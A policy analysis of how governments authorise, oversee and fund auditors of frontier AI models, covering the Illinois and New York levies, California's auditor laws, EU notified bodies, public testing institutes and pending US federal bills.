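DLA Piper points out that the Act does not define "internal controls", so one auditor might check that the required people signed the forms, while another might check whether anyone at the company could stop a training run. The Act also does not require a stated level of assurance, so readers would have to judge the auditor's thoroughness from the description of methods, if the developer has not redacted it.

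**A federal substitute.** Large developers must file a disclosure statement and pay a fee in Illinois from 2027, but they may eventually be able to follow federal rules instead of most of the state's. The state's emergency management agency, in consultation with the attorney general, can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as equivalent. The federal rules must address catastrophic risk in a substantially equivalent way, and their requirements for incident reporting and independent audits must be at least about as strict as the state's. A developer that declares it will follow the federal rules, and does follow them, is treated as complying with the Act. If it breaks them, it also breaks Illinois law, so the state can enforce them even if the federal government does not.

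No federal law required such audits when the Act was signed. DLA Piper describes a bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that would make large developers hire federally licensed auditors. The White House accord probably would not qualify as a substitute, because the federal document has to require audits and the accord is voluntary.

### External evaluation under the EU code

According to Hurel and colleagues, developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to giving independent external evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". Where appropriate, this includes access to a model's internal components and to versions without safeguards.

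The code is therefore more explicit than the Illinois Act about testing models, but less explicit about checking the company. The two can produce very different findings about the same developer. For example, an external evaluator in Europe might find that a model gives real help with cyberattacks, while an auditor under the Illinois Act correctly finds that the developer followed its own lax framework.

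The code also covers more kinds of harm than the California and New York laws on which Illinois modelled its own. Brundage and colleagues judge that the code fully covers misuse, unintended behaviour and information security, and partly covers social effects such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. They find that both state laws leave out social effects entirely.

The code's weakness is that the words "sufficient" and "appropriate" are vague. Hurel and colleagues note that it does not define what appropriate access means in practice, and that there is no agreement on how to interpret sufficient access. A developer in a hurry might consider ten days sufficient even if the evaluator needs that long just to set up the tests.

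### Audits take months and models change in weeks

An audit report can be out of date before it is published. Suppose an auditor starts a four-month audit of a model in January. The developer replaces the model in March and gives the new one a web browser in April. The auditor delivers the report in early May, and under Illinois law the developer has 30 days to publish it. The report may therefore not be public until June, three months after customers stopped using the model it describes.

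A quicker audit would mean relying more on what the company says, as at AAL-1. The developer could instead hold back each release until the auditor had finished, but this would delay it by months in a race where a few weeks matter. It would also make the auditor a gatekeeper, and the Illinois Act does not require an audit before release.

Brundage and colleagues propose *continuous auditing*, in which the auditor checks each part of a company about as often as that part changes:

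| What the auditor checks | How often |
|---|---|
| Governance, safety culture, security, plans for incidents | Once or twice a year |
| Training runs, releases, serious incidents | Each time one happens |
| Behaviour of the live service, its filters and settings | All the time, by automatic monitoring |

In the example, the auditor's findings about who can stop a release would probably still be true in June. The new model would have prompted a short review in March, and the monitoring software would have flagged the web browser in April. The auditor would also list the conditions under which each conclusion holds, such as the model version and its safeguards.

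This requires deciding which changes matter. Counting every small edit would put any conclusion out of date within a week, while counting only new models would leave the web browser unreviewed. Accountants have rules of thumb for how large an error must be to count as material, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AI auditors have not yet agreed on an equivalent.

Automatic monitoring also produces false alarms. If the software tracks 200 measures of a model's behaviour every day, and each has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm, an expert has to investigate about two a day, or 730 a year. A less sensitive setting would reduce that number but might miss a gradual change. The software also can't detect changes in behaviour it doesn't measure.

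Large developers could probably afford these audits. On the estimates above, a developer that released six models a year and paid for an AAL-1 audit of each would spend $1.8 million to $3.6 million, close to the several million dollars a year for AAL-3. If continuous auditing cost $5 million a year, that would be 1% of revenue for the smallest company that Illinois requires to have an audit, and 0.025% for a company with revenue of $20 billion. Automation could make audits cheaper, but Brundage and colleagues expect that auditors of more dangerous models may need to spend more on computing power, which could cancel out the savings.

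Security and independence may be harder problems. Intruders can target an auditor's permanent connection to a developer's systems at any time, and Hurel and colleagues rate lasting access to the computers that run a model as high-risk because it is the hardest kind to detect and revoke. An auditor who spends years at one company is also more likely to form the friendships that Chiodo worries about.

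Some parts of continuous auditing could start before these problems are solved. A review after each major release needs only an auditor who is available at short notice, not a permanent connection or new technology. Illinois requires only the annual audit, however many models a developer releases between audits.

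## Who can authorise AI auditors

New York City keeps no list of approved auditors, and Illinois requires frontier auditors to have "demonstrated competence" but leaves it to the developer to find one. In both places, the audited company makes the first judgement about whether its auditor is good enough. Governments can also give that judgement to someone else, or do the audits themselves:

| Arrangement | Steps | Who judges the auditor | Example |
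|---|---|---|---|
| No authorisation | A company hires an auditor, who reports; a regulator or court may object later | The company | New York's bias audits |
| Licensing | A public body publishes criteria, admits auditors who meet them and expels those who stop meeting them; companies choose from the list | The public body | California's independent verification organisations |
| Accreditation | A national accreditation body checks a certifier against a standard; the certifier audits companies and issues certificates; the accreditation body returns to check again | The accreditation body | Certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001 |
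| Direct public audit | A government gives a public body the task and the staff; the body examines systems itself and reports | Ministers and legislators | A public institute that tests frontier models |

AI auditing got started more easily because auditors needed no authorisation. Groups such as METR and Apollo Research worked out many of their tests as they went along, so a licensing office would have had little basis for approving them. But customers and the public cannot easily tell a good auditor from a bad one. This matters less in New York, where the city prescribes the calculation that auditors make. An auditor of frontier AI has to choose the tests and interpret the results, so a weak one can follow every rule and still miss a danger.

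### California's two laws

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws about AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. Fox-Sowell (2026) reports in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* that SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations (IVOs) and AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors.

Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an IVO is an auditor that the state's Government Operations Agency has designated as expert in assessing AI risks. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the rules for designation, but the law sets no date for the first designation. Applicants must submit their qualifications, the benchmarks and methods they propose to use, and documents for verifying the application.

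The agency must consider at least four things about each applicant:

- whether it can assess the risks of an AI system in operation and identify the measurements behind its assessment;
- whether it has staff with enough technical expertise;
- how it handles conflicts of interest;
- whether it is independent of the companies it assesses, with no operational or management ties to them.

An IVO may charge those companies market rates, as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation. It must take into account conflicts of interest, false statements, poor records, cybersecurity lapses, failure to follow appropriate standards, and any other conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity or competence.

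To develop the criteria, the agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the systems well, and rival companies have some reason to monitor one another. But every company involved would benefit from criteria that undemanding auditors could meet.

Once designated, an IVO reports to the agency and the legislature every year on its methods and on changes to its governance or funding that affect its independence. It does not have to report what it found at any company, so the agency could learn that an IVO had adopted a new test for hacking ability without learning how many models failed it.

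No developer has to hire an IVO. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. A developer might still want an audit in case someone sues it. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The developer could use a favourable audit as evidence that it took care, but if it had ignored an audit's warnings, the claimant could use that audit against it.

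Earlier drafts would have benefited developers much more. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a version that gave civil immunity for harm caused by a certified model. A version summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) replaced immunity with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified model had exercised reasonable care. The enacted law contains neither provision, which makes it harder for a careless company to use a certificate to avoid liability but also gives companies less reason to pay for one.

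The legislature also dropped a plan for public standards. The July 2026 version of the bill would have created a commission to write a minimum standard for compliance with state law and an advanced standard for safety, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). IVOs would have been auditors able to apply the advanced standard. Technology trade associations opposed that version. Under the final law, each IVO proposes its own benchmarks, so two IVOs could test the same model in different ways and disagree about it.

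AB 1405 is less selective but compulsory. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the same agency, according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. A laboratory that only tests whether a model can write malicious software would probably not need to register.

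To register, an auditor pays a fee and provides its contact details, the California laws it audits against, any accreditations it holds, a description of up to 500 words, and its standard operating procedure. The procedure must name the standards the auditor applies and explain the basis for any claims that its methods are accurate. The law does not require the agency to test an auditor's competence before issuing a registration number. Auditors must print this number on all their advertising, and customers could easily mistake it for an endorsement, even though the agency must state on its website that registration is not one.

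The law has more rules about how auditors behave after they register. They may not audit their own work or seek a job with the audited company during the audit. Anyone who worked for the company on the matter under audit must wait 12 months before auditing it. Each report must describe the audit's limits, including any important gaps in the auditor's access, and auditors must keep their evidence for at least ten years. Accountants can instead meet the reporting and independence rules by following their own profession's standards.

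Anyone can report misconduct through the agency's website, and auditors are not allowed to stop their employees from doing so. The agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to correct the problem, and refer the case to the attorney general. If the auditor is an accountant, the state's accountancy board investigates. This approach relies on someone noticing bad work, and often only the audited company and the auditor will have seen enough to notice.

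| | IVO (SB 813) | Registered auditor (AB 1405) |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Optional | Compulsory for covered audits from 2029 |
| Competence check before admission | Yes | No |
| Required report | Yearly, to the agency and legislature, on methods and independence | After each audit, to the audited company, on findings |
| Loss of status | Suspension or termination, under procedures still to come | Removal from the register, after notice |

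Neither law requires anyone to have an audit, so the first demand for California's IVOs may come from elsewhere, such as a developer that wants to show its auditor has the competence Illinois requires.

Virginia considered licensing independent verification organisations (IVOs) but decided to study the idea first. VPAP's *HB797* (2026) summarises the original bill, under which IVOs would have applied for a licence from the state's information technology agency. The act in Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Uncodified Acts* (2026) instead directs a legislative commission on technology to evaluate whether a framework for IVOs is feasible. The commission must consider, among other things, whether anyone can measure the risks, how well current methods show that safeguards work, and what a framework would cost. If it recommends a framework, it must also examine licensing and which agency could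 manage it. Its report was due on 1 November 2026, and Virginia General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) lists $25,000 for the work.

### Accreditation and Europe's notified bodies

A licensing agency has to decide for itself what makes a good AI auditor. With accreditation, a government can instead use the accreditation bodies that already check laboratories, inspectors and certifiers in many other trades. These bodies read a certifier's files, interview its staff and observe some of its audits.

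ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, is the standard for firms that certify AI management systems. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, which bars them from selling advice on such systems and requires anyone who has advised a company to wait two years before auditing it. ISO/IEC 42006 adds that certifiers must allow enough time for the size and complexity of the company's AI work, and that audit teams must understand AI technology and its risks as well as management. A firm that has spent years certifying information security therefore can't use the same auditors unless they also have this AI knowledge.

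Accreditation gives a buyer reason to believe that the certifier followed the standard competently, but it cannot make up for a weak standard. ISO/IEC 42001 lets suppliers set their own limits on bias, so even an accredited certifier will accept whatever limit a supplier has chosen. Certifiers can also sell ISO/IEC 42001 certificates without accreditation, so buyers need to check who, if anyone, has assessed the certifier.

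The EU combines accreditation with licensing. Under its AI Act, an outside assessor of high-risk systems must become a *notified body*. The assessor applies to a public authority in its own country, usually with an accreditation certificate, though it can submit other evidence. It must be independent of the system's provider and the provider's competitors, and it may not do consultancy that would compromise its judgement. If the authority is satisfied, it notifies the European Commission and the other member states, which have two weeks to object if the assessor is accredited and two months if it is not. The authority continues to monitor the notified body and can restrict, suspend or withdraw its status.

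Most kinds of high-risk system will never go through a notified body:

| System | Who checks it before sale |
|---|---|
| Tools for hiring, credit scoring, public benefits or marking exams | The provider |
| Remote face recognition, emotion recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body |
| The same biometric systems, for police or immigration authorities | As above, but a public supervisory authority takes the notified body's place |
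| AI in medical devices, lifts and other regulated products | Whoever the law on that product names, often a notified body |

The Act calls the procedure *internal control* when the provider does the checking. The provider confirms that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines its own technical documentation, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. The supplier of a hiring tool in Europe can therefore sell it without an outside audit, whereas an employer in New York needs one before using it. Legislators explained in the Act's preamble that it was appropriate to limit the role of professional certifiers at first because their experience was mainly in product safety.

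The delay in Europe's standards could increase outside checking of biometric systems. A provider can use internal control only if the relevant standards exist or the Commission has issued specifications to replace them. If neither is ready when the rules take effect in December 2027, every provider of such a system will need a notified body.

An authorised assessor can still miss a serious problem, as happened under older product laws. For years the French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone while TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, approved its quality system without testing the implants. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to inspect devices or make unannounced visits, although they had to act on evidence of a problem. The EU has since made unannounced visits compulsory for medical devices. Under the AI Act, a notified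 body that finds a provider's tests inadequate must run its own.

### Britain's plan to build a profession first

The UK government considered accrediting AI assurance firms in its 2025 roadmap. But an accreditation body needs a settled standard to check firms against, and the government had already concluded that methods for auditing AI were too immature to certify. It decided to start with individual practitioners, and planned to bring together professional bodies and other organisations to write a voluntary code of ethics and a framework of the skills AI assurance requires. These could later become the basis for certifying or registering practitioners.

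Skills probably go out of date more slowly than tests. An auditor who can judge whether a test measures the right thing can apply that skill to next year's model, while a certificate for a particular test might be useless by then. But a professional qualification does not control the firm that employs the auditor. If a well-trained auditor finds a serious flaw, a manager may still tone down the report to keep the client. A voluntary code also leaves unqualified people free to sell audits.

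Illinois is taking these steps in the reverse order. It will require audits from 2028, although there is no established profession to do them. Its deadline may lead people to train as auditors sooner than a voluntary British code would. But the first compulsory audits may be poor, and companies may treat them as the norm.

### Public institutes and their independence

Governments can avoid judging private auditors by testing models themselves. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests models that developers agree to give it access to. It tells the developers what it found and publishes some of its results. The institute has no legal power to demand a model or stop a release, so a developer could refuse to take part.

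Its US counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), also works by agreement. Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In May 2026 it signed new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

Public testers do not need to win clients, but politicians can put pressure on them. CAISSI belongs to the Commerce Department. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported, citing The Information, that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs its science and technology office, and to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director.

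In November, two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or tone down the centre's findings to please the industry, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which carried the story. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money.

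CAISI was never strictly independent of the president, since it is part of the Commerce Department and so of the executive branch. But it used to have a director and publish its findings. ABC News reports that the administration hired and fired one director within days in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been filling in. The centre has also stopped publishing its research. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials told the centre to pause public reports on models while the administration implemented an executive order.

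The pause makes the centre less useful as an auditor even if nobody has changed its findings. Developers can still fix the flaws it reports to them privately, but the public gets no assurance from tests whose results it cannot see. Legislators could protect a public auditor by giving its head a fixed term and requiring the auditor to publish a conclusion on each model, with dangerous details removed. They would also have to decide whether it may demand access, because an institute that can test only by invitation has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it tests.

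### Dividing the work between public and private auditors

A government does not have to give every part of an audit to the same kind of auditor. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine auditing regimes, including those for nuclear safety and the life sciences, to work out who should audit advanced AI. Their three-step logic considers the following:

1. **Risk.** The more harm a failure could do to people outside the company, the stronger the case for a public auditor.
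2. **Sensitive information.** A public body is better placed to handle material that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, such as a model's weights or details of biological weapons.
3. **The cost of verification.** If a company's claims are expensive to check, a private auditor may be tempted to cut corners, and a supervisor could catch it only by repeating much of the work.

Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should be directly involved in safety-critical audits of frontier models, especially those that need grey-box or white-box access. Private auditors under public oversight could do the black-box tests and the audits of governance and security, for which other industries have established methods.

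If a developer's model might help someone build a biological weapon, government scientists would test the version without safeguards. A private firm could check who had authority to delay the release and how well the company protected the weights. The two teams would need to share their findings. Government scientists might accept a dangerous ability in a model that only 20 trusted employees can use, but not if the private firm finds that 2,000 people have access.

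The division also depends on capable public auditors. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of staff. They also want public bodies to have extensive access to models and facilities, which neither the British nor the American institute can legally demand. Nuclear regulators, by contrast, have had decades to build their staff and powers. A government that has an understaffed institute audit the most dangerous models may get worse audits than it would from a good private firm.

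### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that governments license private organisations to regulate AI companies, not just audit them. They argue that legislators lack the technical knowledge to turn public demands into detailed rules, and that companies left to regulate themselves do not answer to the public. Governments would set the outcomes they want, and each AI company would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator of its choice. The regulators would compete to develop better and cheaper methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that failed to deliver the outcomes.

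Suppose a government wants self-driving cars to cause no more than one serious injury per 100 million miles. One private regulator might rely on simulations, and another on sensors that report every near miss. The government would not need to know in advance which method worked better, because it could compare the injury rates of the cars each regulator supervised.

IVOs come partly from this idea. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* (2026) describes them as an approach based on outcomes and markets, and Hadfield gave the opening address at the workshop it reports on. Fathom also sponsored SB 813. But California's law lacks two essential parts of a regulatory market, since companies do not have to hire an IVO and the state has not set outcomes for IVOs to achieve.

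One objection is that a government without the expertise to regulate AI also lacks the expertise to police private regulators. Companies that can choose their regulator may prefer a lenient one, and a licensing agency can't punish leniency unless it can recognise it. Suppose a licensed organisation carries out 20 audits a year and misses a serious flaw in two of them. If the agency repeats three audits chosen at random, it has only a 28% chance of picking at least one of the faulty ones. It would have to repeat six to raise that chance above 50%. Its staff would also need enough skill to find what the first auditor missed.

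Supporters can reply that repeating six audits takes fewer people than doing all 20, and that the agency doesn't have to invent the methods it checks. The agency could also plant flaws in a test model, give that model to every licensed organisation, and see who finds them. This would save a lot of work, but someone in government would still have to know which flaws matter. In the United States, one might expect such people to work at CAISI, which has no permanent head.

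The proposal works best when failures are frequent enough to count. A government could compare two regulators of self-driving cars by their accident records after a year or two. It cannot do that for catastrophic risks, because a lenient regulator and a strict one will probably both have perfect records until a catastrophe happens. The licensing agency would have to judge their methods instead, which requires the knowledge that Hadfield and Clark believe governments lack.

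### What Congress might authorise

Both main approaches are now before the US Congress. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create licensed private auditors. Its name stands for Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in July with Lori Trahan, a Democrat.

The bill sorts developers by size. According to Policy Gradients, a newsletter from the US think tank Foundation for American Innovation, every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new frontier model. A "large" developer would also need an outside auditor to certify that it follows its own published framework. That auditor would have to show basic competence but would not need a federal licence. A "very large" developer would need a licensed IVO to judge whether its safety practices are adequate.

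The last requirement would go further than the Illinois audit, but it would apply only to the biggest companies. As in Illinois, a developer classed only as "large" could still pass by following its own rules, even if they were undemanding and its model was equally dangerous.

The bill developed from the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that would have made large developers hire federally licensed auditors. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) lists independent verification and the federal testing centre under the same title. The provisions on transparency and verification would have expired after three years, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). An expiry date would force Congress to review the results, but a firm might hesitate to hire and train specialists for a licence that could end after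 three years.

Congressman Jay Obernolte's office says the FRONTIER Act would also create a uniform national standard for transparency, auditing and catastrophic risk reporting, to prevent a patchwork of state rules. Developers would then have one set of requirements to meet, but if Congress made the standard too weak, states might no longer be able to demand stricter audits.

OpenAI supports the bill's independent audits, according to CBS News (*OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, 2026). Germer (*The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, 2026) calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight will begin too late unless companies keep records as events happen and the verification is truly independent. Licensing auditors cannot make up for missing records, because even an excellent auditor will struggle to reconstruct a decision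 that nobody wrote down.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would rather have the government test AI models itself. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers that exceed a computing-power threshold would have to submit their models before putting them on the market. Unlike CAISSI, the programme would not depend on developers' consent.

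Neither bill has become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September. Until Congress acts, developers choosing an auditor under the voluntary White House accord will have no federally licensed ones to choose from.

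## How governments can raise the money

A government has costs even when companies pay for their own audits. Officials have to read the reports, register or license the auditors, investigate complaints and take offenders to court. The money can come from five main sources:

| Source | Who pays | Who controls the money | How stable it is | Incentive it creates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General taxation | Taxpayers | The legislature, usually year by year | Depends on politics and the public finances | The agency tries to please politicians |
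| Fees for a service | Companies that want a test or a decision | The agency, within rules set by the legislature | Varies with the number of applications | The agency works quickly for applicants |
| Registration fees | Auditors, who may pass the cost on | The agency or the legislature | Poor while there are few auditors | The agency prefers not to expel auditors |
| Levy | Every developer above a threshold | The agency, if the law lets it set the budget | Good, unless large payers leave or the law changes | The agency has little reason to save, and may defer to its largest payers |
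| Penalties | Companies that break the law | The treasury, or the body that enforces the law | Very poor | The enforcer pursues the cases that pay best |

If taxes fund an AI agency, no AI company can threaten to cut off its money. But the agency then competes with schools and hospitals for funding every year, and it is hard to show voters that it prevented a catastrophe. Governments sometimes use taxes to fund enforcement of one law and a levy for a similar one. The European Commission charges online platforms for supervising them under the Digital Services Act. According to PYMNTS's *European Commission Has No Plans for Digital Markets Act Supervisory Fee*, the Commission planned no such charge for the Digital Markets Act, the sister law on competition, so the EU budget pays for that work.

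Penalties are a bad way to fund an agency because its income would fall as compliance improved. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) puts the cost of supervising the largest platforms and search engines in 2025 at €42.6 million. The Commission imposed no fines under the Digital Services Act until December 2025, when it fined X €120 million, almost three times that year's costs. An agency funded by fines might also pursue the richest company instead of the most dangerous one. The Illinois General Assembly partly avoided this problem by directing penalties under its Act to one of the attorney general's funds instead of to the agency that administers the Act, but the attorney general also decides whom to sue.

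### The Illinois formula

Illinois and New York have both chosen a levy. From January 2027, each large frontier developer in Illinois must pay the state's emergency management agency a "pro rata share" of the cost of administering the Act. The agency estimates the cost for the current year and adds any deficit from earlier years. Written as a formula, the fee is

F = w(C + D)

where w is the developer's share, C is the estimated cost for the year and D is the accumulated deficit. The shares of all the developers add up to 1. The fee does not cover the audit itself, for which the developer pays separately.

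Suppose there are four large developers. The agency expects to spend $4 million this year and overspent by $800,000 last year, so it has to collect $4.8 million. It could divide this sum equally or by revenue:

| | Annual revenue | Equal shares | Fee as % of revenue | Shares by revenue | Fee as % of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer 1 | $60 billion | $1,200,000 | 0.002% | $2,880,000 | 0.0048% |
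| Developer 2 | $30 billion | $1,200,000 | 0.004% | $1,440,000 | 0.0048% |
| Developer 3 | $9 billion | $1,200,000 | 0.013% | $432,000 | 0.0048% |
| Developer 4 | $1 billion | $1,200,000 | 0.12% | $48,000 | 0.0048% |

Developer 4 would pay 25 times as much under equal shares as under shares by revenue. "Pro rata" normally means in proportion to something, but the Act does not specify what. The agency has one framework and one annual audit report to read for each developer, so equal shares would be reasonable if each developer created about the same amount of work. Revenue is a better measure of what a company can afford. The agency might also consider computing power or the number of models, which are more closely related to the risk.

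If the agency bases fees on revenue, it will have to decide which revenue to count. The Act includes affiliates' revenue in its definition of a large developer. If the agency used the same figure to set fees, Google's fee would depend mostly on its advertising revenue, and a company that sold only AI would pay much less for an equally dangerous model.

The deficit term lets the agency recover the shortfall from later fees when an investigation costs more than expected. Without it, officials might drop an expensive case late in the year because the money had run out. But the agency still has to borrow cash until the next round of fees, and a developer that has just crossed the revenue threshold will pay part of a deficit that built up before then.

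The formula has no matching term for a surplus. If the agency collects $4.8 million and spends $3.8 million, it could ask for less the next year, but the Act does not require this, and the fees are generally non-refundable. The Act also does not require the agency to include its costs in its annual public report, so developers may find it hard to check whether the estimate was reasonable.

### New York and California

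New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Wiley. The department will charge large frontier developers "pro rata shares" of the office's operating expenses, "including all direct and indirect costs" (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). Indirect costs could include rent, or the time of lawyers who also work on other matters.

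New York does not define the share either, but the office could do so through its power to write regulations. The department already charges banks and insurers for their own supervision, so it has experience with levies. If a developer fails to pay, both states can charge it a penalty of "an amount equal to the assessments owed". It is unclear whether this means the unpaid fee or a further sum of the same size.

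The levy was absent from earlier versions of the bill and from California's law on frontier developers, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. But California does charge AI auditors. AB 1405 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set annual registration fees that do not exceed the reasonable cost of running its register of auditors. Under the enacted text at CalMatters, the fees go into a separate fund, and the agency may spend them only after the legislature appropriates them.

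| | Illinois | New York | California (AB 1405) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Registered AI auditors |
| What the fee covers | Estimated cost of administering the Act, plus past deficits | Direct and indirect operating costs | No more than the reasonable cost of the register |
| How payers divide the cost | "Pro rata", undefined | "Pro rata", undefined | The agency sets the fees |
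| When payment starts | 2027 | 2027 | By 2029 |

California's fee could be high for small auditors. In August 2025 the agency estimated that an earlier version of the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to an analysis by the California Senate Appropriations Committee. If 40 auditors registered and split that cost equally, each would pay $125,000 to $250,000 a year. The lowest grade of frontier audit costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000, so a small auditor might spend much of the income from its first audit on the fee. The final law covers a different range of audits, so the estimate may no longer hold. The California Chamber of Commerce and other opponents had warned that the bill would make audits costly and create anti-competitive burdens.

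The legislature can keep the fee down by paying part of the cost from taxes, because the law sets a maximum fee and does not require fees to cover the whole cost. It will probably have to do so at first, since the agency must build the register before any auditor can pay to join it.

### Drug reviews and company accounts

For decades, the United States has used money from industry to fund other kinds of oversight. Since 1992, drug companies have paid *user fees* to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether they may sell a new medicine. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, a company paid about $4.7 million to submit an application with clinical data, and about $440,000 a year for a typical prescription drug already on the market. Fees pay for roughly two-thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs.

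The fee is due whether or not the FDA approves the drug. In exchange, the agency commits itself to deadlines, such as reviewing 90% of standard applications for new kinds of drug within ten months of formally accepting them. Congress renews the arrangement every five years, after the FDA and the industry negotiate its terms. Because the number of applications varies from year to year, the law now raises about 80% of the money from the annual fees and only 20% from applications.

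A government that tested AI models for a fee could copy this split. If it charged only for each test, it would be unable to pay its scientists in a year with few releases, and they could easily find work at the companies whose models they had been testing.

An *accounting support fee* funds the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit listed companies. Congress created the board in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Listed companies pay most of the fee, in proportion to their market value, and stockbrokers pay a smaller part. The fee raised about $375 million in 2025. The audit firms pay only enough to cover processing their registrations and annual reports, so a firm that resents a harsh inspection cannot reduce the board's income much by complaining or closing. Penalties fund scholarships for accounting students, so the board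 has no financial incentive to fine firms.

Illinois collects its levy from developers rather than their auditors, so the levy could fund inspections of auditors, as the accounting fee does. But Illinois has not given its agency that task, and its levy may have fewer than ten payers, while thousands of companies share the accounting fee.

A levy also cannot protect an agency from being abolished. In 2025 the US House of Representatives voted to close the accounting board and move its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission, although the plan did not get through the Senate. State levies on AI developers face a similar risk. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, note that Illinois passed its Act even though the Trump administration strongly opposed state laws of this kind. If Congress overrode those laws, the money would presumably stop.

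### Europe's levy on platforms

The European Union's supervisory fee is the closest existing model for a levy on AI developers, and it now applies to one of them. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining VLOSE* that the Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large search engine because of its 159 million users in the EU.

Each year the Commission estimates what its supervision will cost the following year. It divides the total among the services it supervises in proportion to their average monthly users, and adjusts for the number of days each has been on the Commission's list, according to the rules reproduced by Eurlexa. No company pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income for the previous year. When a company reaches this cap, the others make up the difference.

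If the Commission needed €55 million and one platform had a fifth of all the users, that platform's share would be €11 million. If its owner made a profit of €10 billion, the cap would be €5 million, and the other companies would have to pay the remaining €6 million. If its owner made a loss, it would pay nothing. The rule is awkward for AI because a developer can have large revenue and still make a loss after spending on computing power and research. OpenAI could owe nothing for ChatGPT after a loss-making year, however much work the service created for the Commission. A levy based on revenue or market value would still charge loss-making companies.

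In 2025 the European Commission charged €54.8 million in fees to cover its costs for 2026. It can spend this money only on supervision. The EU budget pays for related work that the fee cannot cover, such as monitoring national laws, which cost €3.6 million in 2025. Each year the Commission must also report its spending to the European Parliament and national governments, in enough detail to show items such as the €150,000 it paid for supervisory travel.

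These accounts show that the Commission spent €15.7 million less on supervision in 2025 than the €58.2 million it had expected, a gap of 27%, partly because it recruited staff later than planned. It will take the surplus into account when it estimates its costs for 2027. If Illinois overestimated its costs by that much, developers would have no clear right to the surplus.

Meta and TikTok challenged their 2023 fees in court. The Commission had used estimates of user numbers from two data companies, Sensor Tower and Similarweb, rather than the platforms' own figures, because the platforms had counted users in different ways and some kept their methods confidential. It explained its method in an annex to each company's bill.

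TikTok objected to the outside estimates and to where the Commission had set out the method. In *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission* (2025), the General Court accepted a common method based on outside data. It reasoned that dividing a bill depends on how many users each service has relative to the others, so it is sensible to count every service's users in the same way. But it held that the method was too important to leave to an annex. The Commission should have put it in a delegated act, a type of regulation on which it must consult national experts and to which the Parliament and national governments can object.

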